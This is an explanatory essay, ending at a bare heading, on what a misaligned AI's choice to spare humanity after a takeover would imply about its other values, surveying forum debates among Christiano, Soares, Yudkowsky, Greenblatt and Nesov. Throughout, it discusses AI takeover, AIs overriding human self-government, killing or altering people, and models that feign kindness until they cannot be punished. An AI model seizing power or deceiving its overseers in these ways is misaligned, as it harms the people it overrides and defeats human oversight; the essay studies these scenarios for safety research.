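# What a misaligned AI's decision to spare humanity would reveal about its other values

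## What sparing humanity means and what it would cost an AI

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have long argued over whether an AI that seized control of the world would kill everyone. Suppose that an AI has taken over but people still live on Earth, with no say in what happens beyond it. The AI is sending probes to other stars and then to other galaxies, where it uses matter and energy for its own purposes. Can we infer anything about what it is doing with the galaxies from the fact that people are alive?

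Whether an AI that spared humanity would also build things in space that people would value depends on why it spared them. Letting people live seems to show some regard for them, and an AI with that regard might build such things. But sparing people may have little to do with what the AI builds elsewhere, because Earth is tiny and leaving its inhabitants alive might take almost none of the AI's resources.

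A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the future of Earth-originating civilization. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, narrows this definition. He excludes cases where some group of humans controls the AIs, where the AIs gained their power through deals with humans that they then largely honoured, or where digital successors of humanity, such as human minds run as software, hold an appreciable share of the power.

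Cosmic resources are all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. This stock is finite. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light leaving Earth today can never reach anything now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. The stock also shrinks every year, which matters a good deal for how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity.

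An AI spares humanity if it has the power to end humanity but keeps humans in existence, in whatever form and for whatever reason. An AI that tries to kill everyone and fails has not spared humanity, because it lacked that power. The definition doesn't depend on how many people survive, so it includes a takeover in which the AI kills billions in the fighting and then leaves the survivors alone.

### The forms survival could take

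Most people probably picture sparing humanity as leaving Earth intact and letting everyone live as they choose. This is also the form of sparing for which an AI would have to give up the most. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, while keeping people in shelters.

Uploading people, which means scanning their brains in enough detail to run them as software, would take even fewer resources. Greenblatt counts this as survival if the person agreed to it, or would be fine with it after learning more and thinking it over, and as death otherwise. Not everyone would accept that distinction. One commenter on the forum copy of Greenblatt's notes doubted that most people would insist on staying biological once they understood their situation, and imagined an AI concluding that it knew better than they did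 what they would want after a month's thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, describe a grimmer version in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI digitises everybody, puts them in a simulated environment and stops intervening, and the first people to master the environment rule it until the stars die.

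A stored brain scan is an upload that nobody runs. Storing it would take very little material. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on how a civilization could spread between galaxies, put the contents of a brain at roughly 100 terabytes, and the densest memory they can reasonably imagine (a diamond with two isotopes of carbon serving as the bits) at 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, scans of all eight billion people would fit into about 130 grams. A comment under the forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI determined to use even fewer resources could skip the scanning, keep some genetic data and the internet archives, and restart humanity once it was no longer in the way. Everyone now alive would be dead, but there would be humans again later. It is debatable whether either option keeps humans "in existence", but in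 both cases the AI would have chosen not to lose humanity for good.

An AI could also keep humans alive but alter them. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires every brain to approve of it. He puts this in the same category as death if it turns people into someone extremely different without their informed consent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare altering humans to what conservationists might do to nature if they could. Many would remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony, and an AI fond of humans could alter them in the same spirit.

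So the bare report that "the humans are alive" covers very different outcomes, some of which Greenblatt would enter in his figures as extinction.

### Why an indifferent AI would be expected to kill

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the basic argument. It concerns an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can achieve more of its goals with more energy and matter.

Such an AI starts out on Earth, so its first factories and computers are here. Burning living things for their chemical energy would let it do everything else slightly sooner. The damage would grow with its industry. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AI would cool its computers with the oceans until the water boiled off, and that it could turn Earth's matter into probes. Later, an AI that wanted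 the Sun's full output could surround the Sun with a swarm of collectors, called a Dyson sphere, and Earth would freeze in the shade.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI could take Earth's resources as well as those in space, in reply to the usual objection that space is so vast the AI could mine asteroids instead. The AI would compare the energy in the biosphere with the effort of collecting it, not with the energy in the Sun. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival, and that destroying humanity looks easier than policing it forever.

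Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts some of this in a comment on the post. But he thinks the burning of the biosphere is negligible, and that ordinary pollution on a vast scale is more likely to kill people, as industry grows as fast as it can and wrecks the climate. His version seems more robust because it requires only an AI that builds quickly without regard for the harm it causes, not giant structures around the Sun or an interest in human bodies as fuel.

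Soares's post supports the claim that an AI with no reason of any kind to keep people alive would end up killing them. Greenblatt, who is much more hopeful about survival, accepts this too. So if people do survive, there was probably some reason for it. None of this shows that a misaligned AI would in fact be indifferent, and Soares says repeatedly in the discussion that his post does not argue that it would.

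### What sparing would cost

Even a very small reason could be enough for an AI to spare humanity, because doing so would use so few of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping biological humans alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks it would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more, but probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Christiano had already reached similar estimates. He thought killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by "more like a month than a year".

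These are guesses, as both men say, but part of the arithmetic can be checked, which helps show where the cost comes from.

To leave Earth its sunlight, an AI would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares leaving this gap in its solar collectors to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. Keeping people alive without the rest of the biosphere would take less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or around two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the gap would be awkward to engineer, because collectors closer to the Sun would naturally orbit faster than Earth and their waste heat would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. But they think it could probably be done.

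But those are fractions of one star. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and they put the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion. If the other galaxies are similar, the reachable universe holds about 10²¹ stars. An AI that left humanity the entire Sun for ever would give up about a billionth of a trillionth of the total.

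The AI would lose more through delay, because each year puts more galaxies out of reach. By Ord's independent estimate, the region that a civilization from Earth could affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, almost regardless of spacecraft speed. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, well within Greenblatt's limit. Losing a billionth would take five years, and losing a trillionth, his figure for uploads, would take about two days.

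Sparing humanity would lose an AI at most a billionth of the 4 billion galaxies, or four galaxies. The month of delay alone would lose it about a fifteenth of a galaxy, and a trillionth of the total is a 250th of a galaxy, or roughly a billion stars. (Ord counts more galaxies, about 20 billion at the speed of light, and on his count a year's delay loses three of them.) The loss is a tiny share of the total but a huge amount in absolute terms, and people disagree about which of the two an AI would go by.

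An AI that spared humanity would also have to spend resources on security, since living humans might build a rival. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the risk of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares's worry about rivals is strongest early on, while the AI is still weak enough for people to hurt it.

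In some cases, an AI would have to give up a lot to spare humanity. Greenblatt names one exception to the usual low sacrifice, an impatient AI that values a month now far more than the galaxies it would lose much later. Another is a race between several AIs that cannot coordinate. Christiano explains that going a few days faster gains almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but can win one of them a far larger share at the others' expense. Killing large numbers of people might also make the takeover itself more likely to succeed, in which case a tiny preference for human life would probably not be enough to prevent the killing. If an AI let people live under any of these conditions, its choice would be stronger evidence about its values than the same choice by a patient AI with no rivals, because it would have sacrificed more.

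### Why a cheap act could have many motives

Sparing humanity would take perhaps a billionth of a patient and secure AI's resources, so the decision would not settle why the AI made it or how much it cared. Someone who takes a short step around a snail may love snails, believe that one should not crush things without need, or want to keep his shoes clean. The AI's decision would show only that its reasons for keeping humans alive outweighed the loss of those resources and any reasons it had to be rid of them. An AI that put half its resources into things humans value would spare humanity, and so would one that cared a hundred-millionth as much.

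Low cost does not supply a motive, either. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that hardly anyone keeps the nearest anthill in sugar, although anyone could afford to. Christiano answers with the many odd things on which people do spend more than a trillionth of what they have (for humanity as a whole, a trillionth is about $100 a year), among them the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they don't believe in. Both observations are correct. Together they suggest that a cheap act happens when some motive happens to be there, and the candidates here are numerous:

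- The AI has broadly humanlike values, meaning goals that share much of what humans care about and that guide its large projects as well as its treatment of humans.
- It has some kindness to weak agents, and spends a little so that powerless beings that already exist get what they want.
- It has a disposition toward restraint: it will not harm or override beings that already exist, though it has no wish to create more of them.
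- Humans loomed so large in its training that it ended up with some specific preference about them, possibly a strange one.
- It expects to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or for their stored brain scans.
- It engages in acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do, and it predicts that some distant party wants humans kept alive.
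- It suspects that it is inside a simulation whose makers reward AIs that behave kindly.
- It expects that others will one day judge it by how it treated its makers, a possibility raised in the forum essay *why asi might preserve its progenitors*.
- It finds living humans useful, as allies while it consolidates power or as objects of study.

Several of these could operate at once. The ones involving aliens, distant trading partners or simulators are forms of outside compensation, which is anything that other powerful parties give an AI, or that the AI expects them to give, for keeping humans alive.

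### Survival, good lives and the rest of the universe

People who discuss AI takeover often conflate three questions: whether humans survive, whether they live well, and whether the rest of the universe is used well. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

In the simulated dictatorship, humanity survives but people don't have good lives. The same is true of another possibility that Yudkowsky and Soares raise, in which the AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however badly they come to fit. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs let humanity flourish as far as a small allotment of matter permits, but keep nearly all of the 4 billion galaxies. Nobody is mistreated, but no human can ever become the equal of the minds in charge, and in the very distant future the allotment runs out. An AI could also kill everyone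 on Earth and fill the galaxies with other kinds of flourishing minds, which would be a horror for the people killed but might still be a good use of the galaxies.

Much of the disagreement in the comments on Soares's post comes from mixing these up. When Christiano pressed him, Soares said he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future, such as one on an asteroid turned into a computer or in an alien zoo. That question mattered little to him compared with the fate of the cosmos. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so a claim that everyone will die has to be true in its own right. The objection is sound, but it doesn't answer Soares's concern, because humanity could survive in a zoo and still lose everything outside it.

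Greenblatt's estimates of how many people would die, including about a one in four chance of human extinction after a takeover, concern only survival. He says separately that a takeover that left humans alive would probably still make the future much less good, with cosmic resources put to much worse uses. That judgement is about surviving a takeover in general, and it leaves open how much the AI's motive for sparing people should change it.

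## The view that care for humans is a sign of broadly humanlike values

On the most hopeful view, people who survived an AI takeover could infer a great deal about what the AI would do with other galaxies from its motive for sparing them. An AI that cares about humans probably does so because of how people built it, and the same process would have given it other human values too. Similarly, someone who hears a stranger use one Scots word expects to hear more, because the stranger probably learned them all in the same place. The AI's care for humans and its plans for other stars might also share a cause, without either causing the other.

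The argument exists mostly in pieces, in forum comments whose writers were usually arguing about whether humans would survive. Assembled, it runs as follows:

1. People are alive because the AI cares about them at least a little, and not because anyone pays it to or because they are useful.
2. That care came from its training. Developers train AIs on human text, have them imitate kind people, and reward them for seeming kind.
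3. The same training gave the AI much else that humans value, such as friendship, curiosity, beauty and the relief of suffering.
4. Those values are strong enough to guide the AI's large projects, as well as favours that it can do for almost nothing.
5. The AI keeps those values as it grows more capable, thinks them over and builds successors.

If all of this holds, the AI is probably putting the galaxies to uses that humans would recognise as worthwhile, even though no human chose those uses.

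The argument is most plausible for an AI that learned a slightly wrong version of what its developers wanted, and much less plausible for one whose goals have nothing to do with what they wanted. A commenter in this debate thought that most of the disagreement about AI kindness arose because Christiano expects AIs to have goals slightly different from the intended ones, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals unrelated to human ones.

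### Christiano's case for a little kindness

In 2023, Christiano made the fullest case that an AI would care about humans, in a long comment on a post by Soares. Soares had argued that the wish for every creature to get what it wants is a human value that other minds need not share. In his parable, humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen, who would gladly kill them all for their resources. The humans protest that sentient beings surely respect one another, and the drones reply that this is peculiar to humans. Christiano didn't dispute that point, but he objected to the impression that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms.

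He measures an agent's kindness to weak agents by the share of its resources it would spend on them. People eat cows, but he thinks they also care slightly about whether actual cows get what the cows want, and wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on kindness to all the world's weak agents, which is over a thousand times the billionth that sparing humanity might take. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, so a person who is sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is sure that it would be a million times less kind than the only known example.

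Christiano also argues from the messiness of preferences. Each human wants many loosely related things, and different humans want different ones. If an AI's preferences are similarly messy, each one is another chance for the AI to be a little kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a million independent preferences of equal strength, each with a one in a million chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. If the AI divides its resources evenly among its preferences, a single kind preference would get a millionth of the resources.

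Training would probably not remove such a small preference, because an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to kindness does its tasks practically as well as one that devotes none. Whether a mind has this much kindness therefore depends on quirks of how it forms. Christiano thinks arguments from first principles about those quirks are weaker evidence than the one example we have, which is humans.

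### The objections he answered

Christiano considered several objections that the human example is a fluke. One appeals to the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. On this objection, humans ask whether AIs will be kind because humans are kind, just as a species obsessed with art might ask whether AIs will like art. Christiano accepts this about art. But he argues that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, so human kindness isn't why people ask this question.

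Others explain human kindness as a malfunction. An instinct to look after babies and relatives may misfire on strangers and animals, or the genome may be too small to specify a more exact instinct. Christiano replies that people can tell relatives from strangers, and the powerful from the weak, yet care a little about all of them. He adds that AI training also malfunctions, and he sees no reason why its malfunctions should produce less kindness than evolution's did. He similarly answers the objection that nobody knows how to align an AI by pointing out that humans became kind without anyone aiming for it.

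Yudkowsky has a longer version of the argument, which Christiano summarises as a list of about ten accidents that made humans kind. Human ancestors, for example, traded favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts, understood others through empathy, and had religions. Few aliens would have a similar history, and no AI would, so on Christiano's reading Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind and AIs about zero. Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against the argument. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds will have had influences of their own, and many small influences tend to average out, unlike one large one. He also names influences on AIs that look stronger than the human ones. AIs imitate kind people, training rewards them for being kind to humans, and everyone around them expects them to appear kind. He would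 accept a chance of about 50 percent, or somewhat lower, but not one near zero.

Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped human instincts while human ancestors were still fairly stupid. If it had continued long enough after people became clever, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers, however, keep training an AI as it becomes smart. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness puts the AI at a disadvantage on its training tasks, but he agrees that an AI will eventually stop being kind if its developers train it long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability.

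This objection also affects the common-cause argument, because continued training would wear away friendship or curiosity too wherever they slowed the AI down. So if some care for humans survived, the training can't have been very harsh. Other human values then had a fair chance of surviving too, unless developers had protected only the care for humans. That seems quite possible, because a company has good commercial reasons to reward an AI for being pleasant to its users and hardly any to reward it for loving beauty.

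A more basic doubt is whether training on human material gives an AI values at all. An AI can understand kindness, and use that understanding to pursue other goals, without being kind. For this reason, one commenter guessed that there is a 90 percent chance that the AIs people are likely to build soon will have no kindness at all, but admitted that the figure was mostly made up. A comment on the forum post *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* argues instead that language models already learn human values from human data. Its evidence is that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, rarely misreads a list of instructions and generally carries them out as the person meant, rather than merely understanding them. This is fair evidence of how a model behaves when given instructions, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a galaxy's resources and no instructions.

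### What else human training would bring

The step from care for humans to other human values looks natural because human text isn't about kindness in particular. One commenter observes that a model trained only to predict text can imitate more or less the whole range of people who write. Developers then shift it toward kindness by training it to be helpful and harmless, though other kinds of training can push it toward seeking power. The commenter thinks an AI built this way would by default be roughly as kind as humans, who build nature reserves.

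A comment under the essay *Varieties of Doom* suggests a route that depends less on what the text is about. If an AI's mind forms in much the same way as a human's, it will tend to regard other such minds, if it can talk with them, as something like close relatives or members of its own community. Such an AI would care about people and also be like them in other ways. Presumably it would want company and conversation for their own sake, and a society of such AIs might look fairly familiar. Experiments could partly settle how far training an AI to have one trait also gives it others.

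But human writers hold a very wide range of values. Another commenter contrasted St Francis, who preached to animals, with Spinoza, who argued (according to the commenter) that animals' suffering was impossible or didn't matter. The commenter also contrasted Gandhi with Hitler, each of whom had millions of fairly ordinary followers. Somebody else asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in exercising power over others. Christiano replied that spite would bring an AI no benefit during training, so AIs face far less pressure toward it than humans did. His questioner thought developers might produce it anyway, by training AIs in groups or by trying to teach them a sense of justice.

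Human values include bad ones, which complicates the common-cause argument. If training on human material passes on human values in general, it passes on the bad ones too, and a galaxy run by an AI with a humanlike taste for domination could be worse than an empty one. If training filters out the bad values, then it doesn't pass on human values in general, and it may also lose good ones that nobody thought to reward.

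### From survival to the galaxies

Christiano does not claim that a kind AI would make good use of the galaxies. He told Soares that the broader point of the post, that concern for all other beings doesn't come free, seemed more important and more defensible than the suggestion that AIs would have no kindness at all. He called this point a necessary step in explaining why handing over the universe to AI is a weighty decision. Soares then asked whether he agreed that the hope of a universe full of flourishing minds of every kind was very much at risk. Christiano said this was closer to correct than the alternative Soares offered, though he was unsure what Soares meant by "cosmopolitan values". He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions, and that allowing one would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody.

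His argument from untidy preferences also fits badly with the idea of a common cause. It works best if an AI has very many independent preferences, so that one or two will probably be kind by luck. But if an AI is kind by luck, its kindness is no guide to its other preferences. In the invented example above, the other 999,999 could be about anything. Care for humans is a good sign only if it is correlated with other human values, and the more tightly an AI's preferences are correlated, the fewer separate chances there are for one to be kind. An AI might become kind by luck or through its human training, but survivors would have reason to be hopeful about the galaxies only if their AI had become kind through training.

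How much the AI cares about humans also matters. By Christiano's estimate, humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weak agents, so an AI that spent only a trillionth would be at least a million times less kind than humans. If training had diluted all of the AI's human values by a factor of a million, and the AI divided its resources among its values in proportion to their strength (which is itself doubtful), everything in it that resembled human values would get about a millionth of the total, or some 4,000 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies. Four thousand galaxies full of worthwhile things would be an enormous amount by ordinary standards, but almost nothing compared with what was possible. Humanity's survival alone wouldn't show whether the AI's human values had been diluted in this way.

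### Would respect for humans mean that alignment was nearly solved?

Some people think an AI's treatment of humans reflects how well its makers did overall. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes on fatalities wrote that minds which respect the actual preferences of existing intelligent beings are a very narrow target among all possible minds. If anyone had reason to think that an AI stood a decent chance of being such a mind, the alignment problem would be "90% solved". The commenter thought the hard part was getting from an AI that kills everyone to one that doesn't, and that it would then be comparatively trivial to get one that benefits humanity, or at least leaves for another star system.

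The commenter was arguing that such an AI is unlikely, but the reasoning also works in reverse. If people found that an AI did respect their preferences, they could conclude that its developers had come close to giving it the intended values, and could hope for good outcomes elsewhere. One point in favor of this view, made by a participant in another forum discussion, is that most of what makes it hard to build an AI that cares about what humans care about would also make it hard to build one that cares about what chimpanzees or aliens care about. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that engineers skilled enough to make a superintelligence care about everything good except novelty would almost surely also be able to stop it from escaping their control before they had finished. They don't find it plausible that an AI would lack only novelty, though,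 and they think that even an AI with many humanlike preferences would be unlikely to make things go well.

Greenblatt replied that a small preference of this kind is reasonably likely by default, even if developers do no more alignment work than is commercially expedient. He noted that humans put some weight on the preferences of existing beings, although this was a narrow target for them too. Elsewhere in the discussion, he put the chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to use a ten-billionth of their resources on it at about 35 percent. The commenter objected that Greenblatt was generalising from one example, since minds that form under different conditions will want different things. The commenter also suggested that if Greenblatt was right, alignment would be fairly easy, because developers would only have to amplify the caring.

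Strengthening an AI's care for humans may be most of the work of aligning it. According to another forum comment, the difficulty lies in making that care consistently much stronger than the ambition, competitiveness and love of power that the AI picked up from people or learned in later training. If an AI seizes the world, something evidently outweighed its respect for what people wanted. If it then spares humanity, its care was strong enough to make it spare people when that required little sacrifice, but not strong enough to prevent the takeover, which is poor evidence that its developers had nearly succeeded. The takeover doesn't rule out humanlike values, since human rulers have seized power too, but it does make it harder to believe that the AI is almost aligned.

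The participants also disagreed about whether "narrow target" is the right framing. A third participant pointed out that developers are deliberately trying to build a mind like their own, not drawing one at random from all possible minds. The reply was that developers don't really build an AI but grow it by a process they don't fully understand, and steer its outward behaviour in the hope that the mind behind it will match. If that hope is sound, it supports the common-cause argument. But an AI that had learned only the outward behaviour would have no reason to keep it up once nobody could punish it, so if it still spared people, it would be for some other reason.

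Even if the commenter is right about how hard each part is, the easy part includes very little. An AI that leaves for another star system has let humans live, but it may do anything when it gets there. Greenblatt's more optimistic view of survival doesn't help much either, because if small preferences for keeping people alive arise by default, survivors couldn't take the AI's care as a sign that anyone had known how to build it well.

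### Whether humans are kind in this sense

Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, which he preferred to call pseudokindness. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow into greater beings and learn the meaning of friendship. He also guessed that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship rather than just fulfil its desires or leave it alone to mature. If this is right, people want to satisfy weak creatures' preferences in ways that also promote other things people value. Even if satisfying those preferences took only a millionth of an agent's resources, the agent wouldn't do it if it could use the same resources for something similar that it liked better.

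Christiano thought this was a strange picture of ordinary people, who would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated the plan. He imagined the creatures talking among themselves before the humans arrive. One hopes the humans will let them get on with their lives using a trillionth of the universe, while another is certain the humans will transform their society in a way about as bad as murder. Christiano sided with the hopeful one, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually think in terms of autonomy and self-determination. Another participant wondered why humans who were worried about getting it wrong wouldn't leave the creatures alone.

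Soares answered that he worried less about creatures who hate the help than about creatures who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. But by the end he conceded that there was perhaps at least a one in a thousand chance that a random misaligned AI would, rather than kill existing humans, keep them and warp them in some direction it preferred.

Soares and Christiano were discussing human survival, but their views also bear on the common-cause argument, though neither drew the connection. Soares thinks human care for weak creatures is bound up with everything else humans value. If he is right, an AI that cared for us in the same way would want to improve us by its own lights, and it would probably pursue the same things in the rest of the universe. Leaving people in peace would suggest a less human kind of care. Christiano treats kindness as a separate disposition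 to let others have what they want, which an AI could have without sharing any human tastes. The kind of care he thinks fairly likely would therefore reveal little about what an AI would do with the rest of the universe. The kind Soares describes would reveal more, but he thinks AIs are unlikely to have it.

### Human training and the AI's own purposes

Vladimir Nesov accepts much of what the common-cause argument claims about training, but still thinks humanity will probably lose the galaxies. In a forum comment, he reasons that the first AIs as capable as people will start without settled goals and will have to work out what they want by thinking it over, much as humans would. If they have absorbed enough human values from texts and other media, and nobody tunes them into something completely alien, they will probably give humans at least enough computing resources to survive on. He also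 mentions the less likely possibility that humans and AIs who think for long enough all arrive at the same ultimate values, in which case whatever the AIs did with the cosmos would also be valuable by human standards.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, his fuller statement from 2025, compares humanity to a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Humans probably wouldn't let such a civilization die out, or treat it badly, if protecting it took almost no resources and carried no risk. But they wouldn't hand over the galaxies or arrange them to suit octopuses. The humans in this comparison have all their ordinary human values and still give the octopuses only protection.

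Nesov also argues that AIs competent and coordinated enough to prevent unwanted changes in their descendants would keep their values indefinitely, including even a minimal concern for humans. In the discussion under the essay, he adds that if the first such AIs resemble today's chatbots, and put off building superintelligence until they know how to do it safely, the superintelligence is more likely to share their values closely. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the exchange with Christiano that an AI's idea of kindness might hold up at a human level of ability but would break down under long reflection, in ways that differ from one mind to another. Another commenter expects competition between AIs to erode tiny amounts of care in particular, unless the AIs learn early on to coordinate. If so, a society of AIs that still had a trillionth part of concern for humans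 would probably have kept its stronger values too. That would give the common-cause argument some support, though the argument would still depend on what those stronger values were.

In the same discussion, Nesov roughly estimated that humanity has a 2 percent chance of getting a significant part of the cosmic resources, a 20 percent chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1 percent chance of being warped against its considered wishes. That leaves about a 77 percent chance of surviving on a tiny share. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. Taken at face value, they imply that learning of humanity's survival should raise the chance of a significant share only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent (2 divided by the 80 percent of futures in which humans survive).

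However, his 2 percent concerns what humanity would get, while the common-cause argument is about what an AI would do with the resources it kept. An AI trained on human text might enjoy some of the things people do, unlike an octopus, which has little in common with humans. Such an AI could keep every galaxy and still fill many of them with friendship and music. Nesov's remark about humans and AIs arriving at the same values comes closest to this possibility, but he gives no figure for it.

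## The view that sparing shows only restraint toward beings that already exist

An AI can refuse to kill people without wanting people to exist. Someone who carries a spider outside instead of killing it would have been just as content if it had never come in, and doesn't want to create more spiders. An AI with this attitude to humanity would leave the people it spared alone and use the rest of the universe for whatever it already wanted, which might include nothing that a human would value.

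This attitude is restraint, which differs from an aim to bring something about. An AI that aims for happy people to exist has a reason to create them in every galaxy it reaches. Restraint gives an AI no reason to act where there is nobody to harm or override. If a plague had killed everyone the day before the takeover, the AI with the aim would try to bring humans back, while the AI with restraint would not.

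The clearest statement of this view is a forum comment whose writer expects AIs trained on human culture to end up, by default, respecting the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose treatment matters morally), including humans and possibly animals. They would avoid stepping on people because people are already here, even if humanity got only a virtual world in some tiny corner. But these values would not be specific to humans, so they would protect octopus people just as well and give AIs no reason to create humans if there were none.

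Nesov makes a similar point from the human side with a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which humans would protect but wouldn't give the galaxies to. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he treats non-coercion as one of the aims that a superintelligence could have. The requirements of this aim would depend on what the world was like before the superintelligence began to reshape it. Some things would persist and keep some autonomy because they already existed, although nobody would choose them as the best things to create. He compares life under such a superintelligence to life under the laws of physics, which people obey in every detail but which don't coerce anyone's will.

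An AI that pursued its goals without regard for people would probably wreck the human habitat, so leaving people alone requires it to change its plans, for instance by slowing its industry until it has built shelters. After a takeover, its restraint is also incomplete. It may refrain from killing people or tampering with their minds, but it has evidently overridden their wish to govern themselves.

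### Why an AI might have restraint and keep it

The commenter on boundaries once thought such restraint implausible in a superintelligence because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. A superintelligence that maximised some formal quantity would treat people as matter like any other. But somebody has to choose that quantity, and the commenter now expects earlier AIs with untidy values, including norms, principles and tastes, to choose it. If those AIs know how to build successors that do as they intend, they won't give them a goal that violates their principles, even where the principles seem to waste resources. The commenter calls this a "deontological prior", after the kind of ethics that judges acts by rules and duties. It depends entirely on what the first AIs find objectionable, so if they are content to wipe out humanity,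 their successors will be too.

Whether AIs would learn this restraint from people depends partly on whether people have it. Greenblatt asked a critic to imagine that humans had kept control and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, and asked whether humans would do something to them as bad as killing them. The critic described a different planet whose conscious inhabitants believe that the best possible future is to build a machine that turns everything, including their own children, into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. Another participant expected humans to upload the aliens whether they liked it or not, because computers made from their planet could run vastly more aliens. A commenter on Nesov's essay pointed to humanity's record with indigenous peoples and with the species it has driven to extinction.

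These cases suggest that people abandon restraint when it takes too many resources, or when what it protects is horrifying. Nesov observes that the species now facing extinction are mostly those that take a lot of money, attention or coordination to preserve. Sparing humanity would take little of a mature superintelligence's resources, so the human record is less worrying than it looks. But an AI that learned restraint from people would presumably learn the exceptions too, and nobody knows whether humans would fall under one of them.

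Habryka doubted whether kindness would survive reflection, the process by which an agent revises its values as it learns and thinks more, and the same doubt applies to restraint. He told Christiano that after reflection he would probably have no special concern for the beings alive in 2022 over possible beings who seemed better to him. An AI that cared about something humanlike might similarly compare existing people to an idealised human and find them a poor match. Christiano replied that impartiality between existing and possible creatures is typical of utilitarians but very rare among everyone else. He doesn't believe that humans as a whole, given time to reflect, would eliminate 99 percent of their kindness to existing agents.

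An AI that reflected in the way Habryka describes might kill everyone on Earth and then fill the galaxies with beings rather like them. An AI can therefore have either restraint or humanlike aims without the other, and humanity's survival is direct evidence only of restraint.

### A millionth of the attainable value

In a 2024 forum discussion, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that humans could have a bright future even if beings with quite different preferences eventually filled the universe. A commenter replied that this looks much worse to anyone with linear returns, meaning someone who values each additional unit of resources as much as the last. In the commenter's view, aligned AIs would secure all of the value attainable from humanity's perspective, while misaligned AIs that kept humans alive and happy but didn't directly care about anything humans value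 might directly secure perhaps a millionth of it. This estimate excluded any value that might be recovered through trade with distant parties.

The commenter gave no derivation for the millionth, and the figure could vary widely. If the AI's own projects are worthless to humans and people make perfect use of whatever they get, humanity's share of the attainable value equals its share of the resources. A millionth would then be 4,000 galaxies, far more than anyone needs to survive. A single star would be one part in 4 × 10²⁰, counting 100 billion stars to a galaxy. The billionth that the AI gives up doesn't go to humans either, since most of it consists of galaxies that recede out of reach during the delay. So for an AI that merely leaves people on Earth, a millionth is far too high unless the AI's own projects contain something worthwhile.

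The commenter considered the objection that humanity would do no better, because people would spend nearly everything on themselves. The commenter guessed that human use of the resources would be about 50 percent selfish, or 90 percent by naive extrapolation from billionaires. Even at 90 percent, the remaining tenth is 100,000 times as large as a millionth.

Barnett answered that, from an impartial point of view, he had no strong preference for humans over most AIs that developers would produce by default, except where this conflicted with what he wanted for people now alive. He also thought AIs might be more altruistic than humans, since developers will probably select for altruism, whereas evolution selected for selfishness. As his exception illustrates, a person's special concern for existing people can be poor evidence of who they would want to control distant galaxies.

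He also rejected linear returns, saying he would prefer a 99 percent chance of controlling 1 percent of the universe to a 10 percent chance of controlling 90 percent, although the latter gives about nine times as much in expectation. For someone with this preference, each additional galaxy matters less, and the last few hardly matter. An AI with the same preference would readily give up a few galaxies, but critics of the case for slight kindness doubt that an AI would have it.

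### Whether slight care survives the size of the universe

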